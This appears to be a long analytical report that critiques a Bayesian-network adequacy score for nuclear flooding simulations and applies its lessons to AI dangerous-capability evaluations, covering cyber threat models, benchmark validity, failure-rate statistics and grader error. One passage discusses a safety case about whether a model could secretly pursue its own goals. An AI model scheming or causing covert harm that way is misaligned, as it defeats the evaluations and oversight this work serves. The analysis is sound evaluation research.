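The weights come from a formula with one term for the quality of the experiment and another for its closeness to reactor conditions:

weight ∝ m × EMU + n × RPP

EMU stands for experimental measurement uncertainty. Despite its name, a higher value means the experimenters understand their uncertainty better. It ranges from 0.001, if the uncertainty is unknown or the data are badly biased, to 1, if the experimenters have characterised the uncertainty well for every test. The factor m is the importance of the experiment, which depends on its quality and relevance.

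The "reactor prototypicality parameter" (RPP) measures how close the experiment is to the real plant. It is the value of a dimensionless number in the experiment divided by its value in the plant. The factor n is the importance of the physical process, which engineers take from the PIRT.

For the flood, the dimensionless number is the initial depth of the water divided by the distance from the gate to the object. Its value in the application is 0.1. The dam-break experiments cover values from 0.1 to 0.26, which just includes the application's value, so Lin and Dinh set RPP to 1. The moving-solid experiment has a value of 0.017, so its RPP is 0.017/0.1 = 0.17.

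Lin and Dinh rate the moving-solid experiment as more important (m = 3) than the dam break (m = 1), because its data come directly from a test facility with repeated runs. They rate the physical process as highly important in both (n = 3). Putting their inputs into the formula gives:

- dam break: 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 1 = 3.1
- moving solid: 3 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.17 = 0.54

Almost all of the dam break's weight comes from its closeness to the application. Dividing each number by the total, so that the weights add up to 1, gives 0.85 and 0.15.

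Lin and Dinh publish different weights, 0.73 and 0.27, which follow from printed values of 0.43 and 0.16 where the formula gives 3.1 and 0.54. A difference in units cannot explain this, because the ratio of the dam break's value to the other is nearly six to one using the formula but less than three to one in print. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, the flooding simulation would score 91%.

The EMU values are also inconsistent. Lin and Dinh define level 1 as 0.01 and level 2 as 0.1, but in the flooding case they swap the two, entering 0.1 for the dam break (level 1) and 0.01 for the moving solid (level 2), so the experiment with no information about its uncertainty gets the better value. Correcting this changes the weights to about 0.79 and 0.21 and the score to 87%. The same two experiments can therefore score 83%, 87% or 91%, depending on which published numbers one trusts.

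Lin and Dinh say the formula is only meant to illustrate qualitatively how an experiment's quality and closeness should affect its weight, but the network uses the weights as probabilities. For example, if the dam break indicates that the simulation is adequate and the moving solid indicates that it is not, the network assigns a probability of 0.73 to the simulation being adequate.

### Changing the numbers

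Because so many inputs are uncertain, Lin and Dinh vary them to see how much the score changes. If it barely changes, they regard it as robust. Otherwise, they suggest using the range of scores to express the level of confidence in the analysis.

The dam break's weight, *w*, has the largest effect. The dam break scores 100% and the moving solid 36%, so the combined score is:

w + (1 − w) × 0.36 = 0.36 + 0.64w

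As *w* rises from 0.438 to 1, the score rises from 0.64 to 1. Lin and Dinh write that they varied each probability by 10%, but 0.438 is 40% below the starting value of 0.73, and their chart captions give 40%. A 10% change in either direction would keep the score between 0.78 and 0.87.

They also test what happens if nobody has verified the scaling grades, by setting the chance that the scaling is sufficient to 50% for both experiments. The combined score falls to 71%. Under the paper's tables, each experiment's data are now applicable with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so each experiment scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, or 70%. That is 30 points lower than before for the dam break and 30 points higher for the moving solid, whose scaling was previously treated as definitely insufficient. The combined score falls because the dam break has more weight.

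The printed tables give exactly 70%, whatever the weights, but the paper's chart shows 70.92%. Replacing the table's 0.25 with 0.3 for the dam break and 0.2 for the moving solid reproduces the chart's value. It also reproduces the chart's full range, from 62.7% to 79.1%, as the chance of sufficient scaling in the dam break goes from 0.3 to 0.7. Lin and Dinh therefore seem to have used probability tables for the two experiments that differ slightly from the one they published.

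They conclude that engineers should verify the scaling grades and examine the weights carefully. The score stays above 50% in both analyses, which they consider more informative than two contradictory verdicts. In a separate analysis of the network for a single experiment, they found that the validation result influenced the score most.

Varying the inputs shows how sensitive the score is, but not whether it is right. Dinh includes a small example that does compare a simpler network of this kind with the truth. The network had to predict how well a machine-learning model would perform under new conditions, based on its errors under the conditions in which engineers had validated it. There were four levels of performance, and the outcome depended on how they measured the error:

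- With mean squared error, which ignores uncertainty in the data, the network gave the model a two-thirds chance of being at the highest level. It was actually at the lowest.
- With a measure that used some information about uncertainty, the network again gave a two-thirds chance of the highest level, and the model was at the second lowest.
- With a measure that used the uncertainty in both the predictions and the data, the network's probabilities matched the actual ones.

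Dinh takes this as a sign that the estimates improve with more information about uncertainty. The evidence is a single constructed example, but the first two results were badly overconfident.

### From a score to an expected loss

Lin and Dinh also work out how the score could affect a safety analysis. They simulate 60 waves, each lasting about nine seconds, hitting a reinforced-concrete structure. For each wave, they use the highest pressure and impulse (pressure added up over time) to look up whether damage would be light, moderate or severe.

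They assume that an adequate simulation is wrong by at most 20% and an inadequate one by at most 100%. To be cautious, they multiply the predicted pressure and impulse by 1.2 if the simulation is adequate and by 2 if it is not. For a score of 83%, they mix the two:

0.83 × 1.2 + 0.17 × 2 = 1.34

A simulation with a 50% score would need a factor of 1.6. The score therefore determines how much to add to the predictions to allow for error. Lin and Dinh then assign an invented cost to each level of damage ($10 for light, $50 for moderate and $100 for severe) and average the cost over the 60 waves.

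| Adequacy score | Waves causing light damage | Moderate | Severe | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | 39 | 0 | $36.00 |
| 83% | 0 | 60 | 0 | $50.00 |
| 50% | 0 | 34 | 26 | $71.67 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 60 | $100.00 |

Lin and Dinh use the 50% row to represent an assessment without the network, in which the two experiments contradict each other and leave the engineers undecided. Against this baseline, they report that the network reduces the expected loss by 30%, from $71.67 to $50. If the target were a loss below $60, the engineers could stop testing at a score of 83% but would need more evidence at 50%. The flood is equally destructive in both cases, and the calculated loss falls only because the engineers make a smaller allowance for error.

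### Three phases of development

In *Evaluation and Demonstration of Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification (PCMQ) Method*, Lane, Gorman and colleagues present a feasibility study of a similar method on GOTHIC, a simulation program that the nuclear industry uses. They chose one separate-effect test and one integral test for which engineers had already checked GOTHIC against measurements, so that they could compare the method's result with a known answer.

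*Trustworthiness Modeling and Evaluation for a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2024) applies Bayesian networks to an AI system that uses neural networks to recommend actions to reactor operators. It uses one Bayesian network for evidence from the system's development and another for evidence that arrives while the system runs, such as a warning that the reactor's current state lies outside the training data.

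Lin and Dinh expect an assessment to mature in three phases, each of which ends with full documentation and a review:

1. **Scoping.** The engineers agree on what counts as evidence, how the parts of the network depend on one another and what result would be acceptable. The probabilities are very uncertain, nobody knows how far off they could be, and some evidence may be unverified. The uncertainty in the score is large enough to change the safety decision.
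2. **Refinement.** Most of the validation work happens here. The engineers can now put limits on the uncertain probabilities, and the remaining uncertainty affects decisions only in scenarios at the edge of the range they are studying. They also need quality assurance for the software.
3. **Maturation.** The engineers know the distributions of the probabilities precisely, and the remaining uncertainty is unlikely to change a decision. Licensing and regulatory review belong to this phase.

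Lin and Dinh place their flooding case in the scoping phase, so by their definition the 83% is still too uncertain to settle a safety decision.

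## What the nuclear adequacy score measures

Lin and Dinh expect their 83% score to become more certain as engineers refine the probabilities and gather more evidence. Some of the score's problems would remain even with better numbers, because they come from how the network combines evidence.

### Two tests that agree

The final score is a weighted average of the scores for the individual experiments. If a simulation scores 80% on every experiment, its final score is also 80%, whatever the weights and whether there are two experiments or a hundred.

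Under Bayes' rule, a second independent success raises the probability further. Suppose engineers think a simulation is as likely to be adequate as not, and a successful test raises the probability to 80%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. A second, independent test with the same ratio raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. Averaging makes sense when two people give opinions on the same evidence, but the dam break and the moving solid were separate experiments, and each gave the simulation a new chance to fail.

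An average also can't exceed its highest component, so a second success can lower the score. The flooding software scored 100% on the dam break alone, but its combined score fell to 83% after it predicted the moving-solid measurements to within 6%. The engineers could have kept the 100% by leaving out the second experiment. An AI developer whose tests were scored this way would have the same reason to leave out the weaker ones.

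Improving an experiment can also lower the score. Suppose the moving-solid test had come closer to the conditions of the flood, with a dimensionless number of 0.05 instead of 0.017. That is still below the target of 0.1, so the test would still fail on scaling and score 40%. But the formula gives more weight to experiments that are closer to the application, so that 40% would count for more. With the published formula and inputs, the combined score would drop from 91% to 80%, even though the predictions were just as accurate.

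The average takes no account of whether two experiments share a weakness, either. Let A and B be the probabilities that each experiment indicates adequacy, J the probability that both do, and *w* the weight of the first. The network treats the simulation as certainly adequate if both indicate it and certainly inadequate if neither does, so the score is:

J + w(A − J) + (1 − w)(B − J) = wA + (1 − w)B

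J cancels out. The score is the same whether the experiments are independent or always succeed and fail together.

### Which way the arrows run

Experts fill in Lin and Dinh's tables by directly estimating how likely the simulation is to be adequate, for example if the data are applicable but the predictions don't match them. They don't have to estimate how often an inadequate simulation would match the experiment, although the value of a match as evidence depends on that.

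The NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model for Quantifying the Probability of Software Failure* (2018) uses a wet lawn to illustrate the reverse arrangement, in which arrows run from causes to observations and a new observation can change the probability of every cause. Mr Holmes thinks there was a 20% chance of rain overnight and a 10% chance that he left his sprinkler on. Either would certainly have wet his lawn. When he finds it wet, the probability of rain rises to 71% and that of the sprinkler to 36%. Then he notices that his neighbour's lawn, which has no sprinkler, is wet too. In this simplified example, that raises the probability of rain to 100%, and the probability that Holmes left his sprinkler on falls back to 10%.

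Idaho National Laboratory's *BAHAMAS Calculation*, which describes a network for software failure, distinguishes background variables, which provide prior knowledge of a problem, from symptom variables, which are evidence of it. Test data are symptoms. In the flooding case, a match with an experiment would be a symptom of an accurate simulation, and the experiment's scaling would affect how strong that evidence is.

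The flooding evidence could be rearranged this way. The probabilities below are invented, and the calculation assumes that once we know whether a simulation is adequate, its matching one experiment does not change its chance of matching the other.

| Evidence | Chance of a match if adequate | Chance of a match if inadequate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of adequacy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
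| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| Dam break matches | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| Moving solid also matches | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 92% |

The moving-solid test adds little evidence for the simulation, because a poor simulation could often match such a small experiment, but passing it no longer counts against the simulation. Engineers could also measure some of these probabilities by deliberately degrading a simulation, for instance by using coarser particles, and counting how often it still matches the experiment. The detection rate of an AI test is the same kind of probability.

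Lin and Dinh's published tables contain a contradiction. If the data are completely irrelevant, a match is no evidence of adequacy, so the probability of adequacy should stay where it was before the test. The tables give 25% in this case, so 25% is in effect their starting point. But if the data are applicable and the simulation gets them wrong, the tables give 30%, which means that failing a good test would raise the probability of adequacy by five percentage points.

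Lin and Dinh's definition of "inadequate" may help explain this. They call a simulation inadequate if its predictions are inaccurate, but also if its supporting data are irrelevant, insufficient or of low quality. If only some of these faults are present, they call it partially inadequate. The score is therefore partly a grade for the evidence. Such a grade can be useful, but when Lin and Dinh calculate losses, they mistakenly treat it as the probability that the predictions are accurate.

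### Checking the inputs against the project report

The published formula gives 91%, but the published score is 83%. The same mismatch appears in *Development and Application of a Data-Driven Methodology for Validation* (Dinh, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), which has the same inputs, weights and score.

Lin and Dinh may have calculated the weights from a different set of inputs. Their printed values of 0.43 and 0.16 follow if the term for measurement quality is 0.1 in both experiments and the importance of the physical process is one third instead of 3:

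- dam break: 0.1 + ⅓ × 1 = 0.43
- moving solid: 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.17 = 0.16

Two adjustable numbers can always fit two results, so the fit proves nothing, but it is suggestive that both numbers are so round. Lin and Dinh also define the importance factors on a scale from 0 to 1 but enter values of 1 and 3. Dividing all the factors by 3 would leave the weights unchanged, so the change of scale doesn't explain the discrepancy.

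For the moving-solid experiment, Lin and Dinh measure closeness to the flood with the same ratio of depth to distance that they use for the dam break. But they write that the important numbers for this experiment are the object's density relative to the fluid and its volume relative to one simulated particle, and the weight includes neither.

Lin and Dinh also rate the experiment as highly relevant to forces on stationary structures, although its object falls or floats. An assessor could reasonably fail it on relevance, as they fail the curved pipe. The moving-solid score would then be 25% and the combined score, using the published weights, 80%.

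An outsider can find these problems only because Lin and Dinh published their tables. A panel of experts that just declared the simulation adequate could have made similar mistakes that no one could trace. Being traceable is an advantage of the network even if the 83% is wrong.

### The 30% reduction in expected loss

Lin and Dinh report that their method reduces the expected loss from $71.67 to $50, but any higher score would reduce it. A company that assigned a score of 100% without running any tests would report a loss of $36, about half the baseline. Lin and Dinh call a decision maker optimistic if they trust the simulation completely, but that person's assessment would rank above Lin and Dinh's own by this measure.

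The 50% baseline is also debatable, because the two experiments don't really contradict each other. The simulation predicted both accurately, and the moving-solid test was too small to settle the question. An engineer without a network could set that test aside and rely on the dam-break test.

Another problem is that the calculation hides the worst outcome. A score of 83% leaves a 17% chance that the simulation is inadequate, and in that case Lin and Dinh's own allowance for error puts all 60 waves in the severe category. At 83%, however, their table has no severe damage at all, because they average the two error allowances before they look up the damage. Averaging the losses instead gives:

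0.83 × $36 + 0.17 × $100 = $46.88

The total is close to the published $50, but $17 of it now comes from severe damage, which would matter to an engineer deciding whether to build a stronger wall.

Robert Youngblood of Idaho National Laboratory told Lin and Dinh that their way of combining adequacy with predictions was arbitrary, which made it questionable whether the framework reduced uncertainty. They reply that a crude method is acceptable in a demonstration, that engineers should recalibrate the numbers as evidence accumulates, and that formal methods are meant to catch errors of reasoning that would otherwise go unchecked. This is a fair defence of the invented dollar values and error limits, but it doesn't justify a measure of success that improves whenever confidence rises.

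### Robustness and calibration

Lin and Dinh respond to doubts about individual numbers mainly with sensitivity analysis. They take some comfort from the score staying above 50% when they vary the inputs. With the scaling grades as published, this is hardly surprising, because the dam break scores 100% and the other component 36%, so the weighted average exceeds 50% as long as the dam break has more than 22% of the weight.

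They want engineers to vary the network's structure as well as its probabilities, but in the flooding case they report only changes to the probabilities and the scaling evidence. Those changes can show that the weights matter, but not whether averaging was the right way to combine the experiments.

Checking calibration would require scores for many simulations that engineers later showed to be adequate or inadequate. If the scores were well calibrated, about 80% of the simulations with a score of 80% would turn out to be adequate. Lin and Dinh have a single flooding case, and nobody knows whether its simulation is adequate.

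The constructed machine-learning example in the project report is the closest thing to a check. In two of its three cases, the network gave the true level of performance a probability of zero. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence because, under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Even in the successful case, Dinh and colleagues report an expected reward for the network that doesn't match its probabilities. Those probabilities equal the true ones exactly, at 53.22% for the medium level and 46.78% for the high level. With the assigned rewards of $50 and $100, the expected reward should be $73.39. They report that figure as the real reward but give $57.80 as the network's estimate.

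Lane and colleagues are interested in the method because designers of advanced reactors may have little operating experience or expertise to rely on. They also hope it can identify which further experiments would be most valuable. Their feasibility study of the GOTHIC program used a better kind of test, one where they knew the right answers beforehand. But GOTHIC was known to suit both test cases, so a method that gave every simulation a high score would also pass. A stronger study would include simulations that engineers know to be inadequate.

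### Other networks in nuclear engineering

Bayesian networks were used in nuclear safety before Lin and Dinh's proposal. *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997) applied one to the computers in nuclear plants. Later projects differ mainly in what their numbers represent.

*A framework for assessment of predictive capability maturity* (Athe and Dinh, 2019) uses validation results and data applicability, as Lin and Dinh do, but adds the quality of the assessment process, such as whether the people who produced the evidence followed the required standards. Lin and Dinh acknowledge that such indirect evidence matters but mostly leave it out.

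Athe and Dinh also set a target level of maturity and measure how far the simulation is from it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried this on a program that predicts when a film of steam will cover a fuel rod and stop it from shedding heat properly. The distance measures progress towards a chosen standard, so reporting it is a more modest claim than reporting a probability of adequacy. Developers can compare the distances for different parts of the assessment and work on the weakest one. Someone still has to choose the target and assign a value to each level.

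Bodda (2020), in *Risk Informed Validation Framework Using Bayesian Approach*, first uses Bayesian statistics to identify the structures and equipment that contribute most to the whole plant's risk, so that engineers can concentrate their validation work there. For these critical parts, he compares two curves showing how the probability of failure rises with flood severity, one from simulation and the other from data. The more the curves overlap, the better the simulation agrees with the data.

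Bodda expresses the credibility of the result as a probability distribution together with maturity levels. Unlike a single score, the distribution shows how uncertain the estimate is. He also adds a "consistency index" to check that validating the parts amounts to validating the whole system. Bodda fits his method into EMDAP, but this is his own proposal, not a change to the NRC's guide.

The NRC's software study estimates the probability that a software fault will stop a reactor protection system from acting when needed. Researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory and partner institutions divided software development into five phases, from requirements to installation. In each phase, developers introduce some defects and reviewers remove some. The number introduced is the size of the software multiplied by the defect density, which depends on the quality of the development work. The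 chance of catching each defect depends on the quality of the reviews.

Nobody can observe "quality" directly, so the researchers used indicators such as how well the developers carried out a hazard analysis. In this network, the arrows run from quality to its indicators. Experts estimated how likely each indicator score would be if quality were high, medium or low. From the scores, the network then calculates how likely each quality level is, a step that Lin and Dinh's network lacks.

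The researchers needed three rounds of expert elicitation, one to check the structure, another to supply the general probabilities and a third to score two real systems. They then updated some of the experts' numbers using published figures and defect records. For simplicity, they assumed that the probability of failure is proportional to the number of defects remaining, and they estimated the ratio from the operating records of similar software. Their final number therefore describes failures, which operators could eventually count, unlike Lin and Dinh's score, which describes a belief that a simulation is adequate.

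### Regulatory standing

The NRC published this study but did not adopt its results for licensing. The researchers had limited data and incomplete knowledge of the two systems, and they wrote in their summary that "the use of these results to support regulatory decision-making is inappropriate." They only wanted to test whether the method was feasible. The report also includes a notice that contractors' publications do not necessarily reflect the NRC's views. At the time, the agency licensed digital systems using fixed engineering criteria instead of estimated failure probabilities.

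Since 1995, NRC policy has encouraged probabilistic risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the available methods and data support it. But the study describes a lack of consensus on how to model digital systems in these assessments.

NRC staff have also formalised judgements about simulations without calculating a score. Lin and Dinh describe a 2018 framework for models of boiling in which assessors build a structured argument that a model can be trusted for its intended purpose, then conclude yes or no. Lin and Dinh object that such arguments depend heavily on expert opinion and want to quantify them further, but their own probabilities also come from experts.

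No regulator appears to have accepted an adequacy score of this kind in a licensing decision. Lin and Dinh leave licensing to the last of their three phases, and Lane and colleagues were still testing feasibility. An AI developer who offered a regulator such a score would have no nuclear precedent to cite.

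## Grading the relevance and precision of an AI evaluation

Lin and Dinh grade test data for relevance, scaling and measurement uncertainty. Relevance and measurement uncertainty carry over to AI evaluations fairly directly. Scaling raises separate problems, because developers often deploy a different system from the one they tested.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. It needs to know whether the model can break into a company's well-protected network and take it over without human help. Its evaluation has three parts (the numbers are invented):

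- **Challenge tasks:** The model gets ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and using it to read a secret file. The tasks come in eight families of five, and each family is built around one type of flaw.
- **Expert red teaming:** Five security specialists each spend two weeks trying to get the model to carry out an attack.
- **Simulated network:** The model makes ten attempts to take over a replica of a company's network.

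Every attempt fails, and the developer would like to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

### From a threat model to a set of tasks

Nuclear engineers use a PIRT to decide which physical processes their tests must cover. The closest equivalent in AI is a threat model, which describes who might use a model to cause harm and how. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, recommends dividing an attack into a "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete. Developers then look for the steps that hold attackers back most and match them to tests. For the example, the result might look like this:

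| Step in the attack | Obstacle to attackers | Challenge tasks | Covered by the simulated network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Low | 5 | Yes |
| Breaking in | High | 20 | Yes |
| Moving between machines | High | 10 | Yes |
| Avoiding detection | High | 0 | No, it has no defenders |
| Stealing or destroying data | Low | 5 | Yes |

The red-teamers can work on any step, but only their notes will show which ones they tried.

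The evaluation doesn't test whether the model can avoid detection. That may not matter for this threshold, because an attack without human help requires the model to complete every step. A model that can't break in is therefore below the threshold even if it can avoid detection.

However, the Forum reports that developers typically have another cyber threshold, for models that significantly help people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. Those people could buy stolen passwords and use the model for everything else, so a model that fails to break in could still meet this threshold. The 20 tasks, though highly relevant to the first threshold, are therefore much less relevant to this one. The Forum adds that the industry has not agreed on what "significantly" means, which makes their relevance to the second threshold even harder to grade.

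A threat model can also be wrong about which steps are necessary. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind reasoned that this would take both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an understanding of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) offers two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. If an AI model could do similar damage with one bad change, even a perfect test of its stealth would not rule out severe harm.

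Data can replace some of the guesswork. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and detailed timelines of past breaches, to identify the steps where AI might help most. This is better evidence than a panel's impressions, but it comes from attackers who had older models and whose attempts were detected. Past data is also a weaker guide to attackers than to steam, because attackers change their methods when they get new tools.

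Someone still has to judge whether a task represents its step. The Forum gives SWE-bench Verified as an example of a benchmark that developers might match to a threat model. It tests whether a model can fix bugs in existing software, which is a rather different task from finding a way into a guarded network. Meta has a threshold for automatically taking over a well-protected corporate network. Jackson and colleagues report that Meta links this threshold to solving complex "capture the flag" challenges as well as a professional would. In these contests, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. This is a closer match, but Meta's threshold concerns well-protected networks.

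### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

Researchers call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, which they selected from more than 46,000 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts answered a standard set of questions about each one. They found that:

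- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Most of these benchmarks measure ordinary abilities such as reasoning, so the percentages may not hold for dangerous-capability evaluations, where some of the faults would be more serious. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can make a model fail questions it could otherwise answer. This makes a product look slightly worse than it is when the benchmark measures ordinary abilities, but it could hide a dangerous capability.

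The review also indicates how well experts agree about a test's quality. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Two reviewers grading the relevance of an AI evaluation could easily disagree as often, and in Lin and Dinh's network a fail on relevance reduces data applicability to zero.

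Experts' judgements of difficulty can be unreliable too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed the results of 22 models on a set of hard science questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, a question's difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. A developer therefore can't assume that a model failing the "easy" hacking tasks would also fail the "expert" ones.

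### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can't grade an evaluation without knowing what it involved. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard with 28 criteria, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. For relevance, developers should describe the threat model, give an example question and say which results would rule the capability in or out. For precision, they should report the number of questions and runs, the uncertainty in the results and how they checked any automated grader. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, an independent body can see it and vouch for it.

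STREAM version 1 covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. It also grades only how an evaluation is reported, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a poor evaluation.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. No report met any of seven criteria, including those requiring an example question, full details of how the testers elicited the model's best performance, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. Reports may have improved since then.

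One of their examples shows how a small choice, such as the answer format, can affect whether a test detects a change. OpenAI gave o3 a version of a virology test in which the model picks one answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. The test's creators recommend a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have thought that the model had not improved.

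Reed and colleagues used a detailed rubric, and for most evaluations two of them scored the report independently before all three discussed it. They still found that scoring "unavoidably required some subjective judgement", even though they were only checking what the reports disclosed, which is easier than judging whether a hacking task resembles a real attack.

Official guidance covers only part of the example. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the capability directly, relates to it in theory or predicts a real outcome. That distinction is useful for grading relevance, but the guidance excludes red teaming and leaves most of the problems specific to testing AI agents to other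 documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, is also about automated benchmarks. A reviewer would therefore get the least help with the example's red teaming and simulated network.

### What a run of failures can rule out

The arithmetic behind the nuclear engineers' 59 runs also gives a limit for any other number of failures. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate *p* that the evaluator can't exclude with 95% confidence is:

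p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Excluding a success rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 attempts. A rate that low can still matter, because an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES* that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run. At $200 per attempt, 3,000 attempts would cost $600,000.

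The attacker also has to pay for attempts, so a developer can base the size of the test on the attacker's budget. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that an attacker who makes *m* attempts has at most a 10% chance of success. The number of failed test attempts it needs is:

n = m × ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4m

The developer must make about 28 attempts for each attempt the attacker can make, assuming the attacker is no better at using the model. The ten runs on the simulated network are too few even for an attacker who tries only once.

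### Four hundred attempts or eight

The 400 failures on the challenge tasks would be much more informative if the attempts were independent, as the formula assumes, but ten attempts at the same task usually aren't. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested several models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the same is true of the hacking tasks, the second to tenth attempts at a task add almost no information. Results may also be correlated across tasks built around the same type of flaw.

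| What counts as one independent attempt | Number | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt | 400 | 0.7% |
| Each task | 40 | 7% |
| Each family of tasks | 8 | 31% |

The same failures therefore rule out anything above 0.7% or only rates above 31%, depending on how similar the tasks are.

NIST makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is harder to estimate because the result also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. A developer who wants to rule out a capability needs the generalised figure, since an attacker won't be limited to the 40 tasks. Strictly, estimating that figure requires tasks chosen at random from the wider set, and Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of benchmarks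 used any random sampling.

NIST also shows how to tell whether a test needs more questions or more attempts at each question. The models it tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, they answered the same question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others, so adding new questions would help most. On the logic questions, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question, so repeated attempts would help most.

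### Hierarchical models

Both NIST and the AI Security Institute recommend statistical models that account for this grouping. HiBayES, the Institute's software, uses a hierarchical Bayesian model. In the cyber example, such a model would assume that success rates are somewhat similar among tasks in a family, and also across families. It would use the data to estimate how similar they are, and pull the estimate for any task with few attempts towards its family's average. It would produce a range of plausible success rates at each level instead of a single percentage.

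Luettgau and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated a success rate of 47% for coding (range 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (range 83% to 85%). Counting correct answers across all the questions would give an overall score of about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model put the overall score midway between the coding and reasoning rates, with a much wider range.

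They recommend hierarchical models for small samples, including those with fewer than 20 results. But a sample with only failures is especially difficult, because it contains no information about whether successes would cluster. The answer then depends heavily on the "prior", which is what the analyst assumes about the success rate before seeing the data.

The conclusion drawn from the ten failed runs on the simulated network depends heavily on the analyst's initial opinion. If the analyst starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, there is a 95% probability after the ten failures that the true rate is below 24%. If the analyst is initially as confident as someone who has already seen 98 failures, the same ten failures lower that limit to 2.7%.

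Luettgau and colleagues reply to this common objection by pointing out that readers can criticize a stated prior, while the assumptions in other methods are hidden. That is true, but a reviewer would still have to decide which prior is reasonable. A better option is to estimate the clustering from stronger models that solve some of the same tasks.

Evaluators can also decide in advance how precise the answer needs to be. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends running more attempts until the range of plausible values is narrower than a chosen width.

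### Errors in the grading

All these calculations assume that the evaluator recognises a success. A program can check whether a model has read a secret file, so grading is rarely a problem for the challenge tasks. Judging whether a red-teaming conversation contains a workable attack plan is harder, and developers often use another language model to do it. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), evaluators commonly either report no uncertainty or run statistics on the automated grader's raw scores as if those scores were correct.

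If a grader misses one in five real successes at random, the limit of 3/n rises by a quarter, to 3/(0.8n), which is a modest change compared with the effect of clustering. A grader that always overlooks an unfamiliar kind of attack is a bigger problem, because no number of attempts would reveal that kind of attack.

The International Network recommends comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample, and the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical framework for assessing a grader's reliability. In the example, though, the model produced no successes, so the sample would contain none. To be 95% confident that the grader misses fewer than 10% of successes, the developer would need to test it on about 29 real successes and find that it recognises them all. Those successes would have to come from human experts or a stronger model.

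The number of attempts in red teaming is also unclear. The specialists change their approach as they learn, so their conversations with the model are not independent. If each specialist counts as one attempt, five failures don't rule out a 45% success rate among similar specialists.

### Grades that two reviewers could apply alike

Precision rests mostly on measurement, at least for automated tests. Relevance rests mostly on opinion, although records of real attacks can inform it. Reviewers are more likely to agree on either grade if it depends on facts that they can look up, as in these definitions:

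| Grade | Relevance | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The model has to complete a step that the threat model marks as necessary, against the kind of target it names. | The highest success rate not excluded is within the tolerable rate, even if each family of tasks counts as one attempt. |
| Partial | The task covers part of such a step, or published data show that it predicts success at the step. | The rate is within the limit only if tasks or attempts within a family count separately. |
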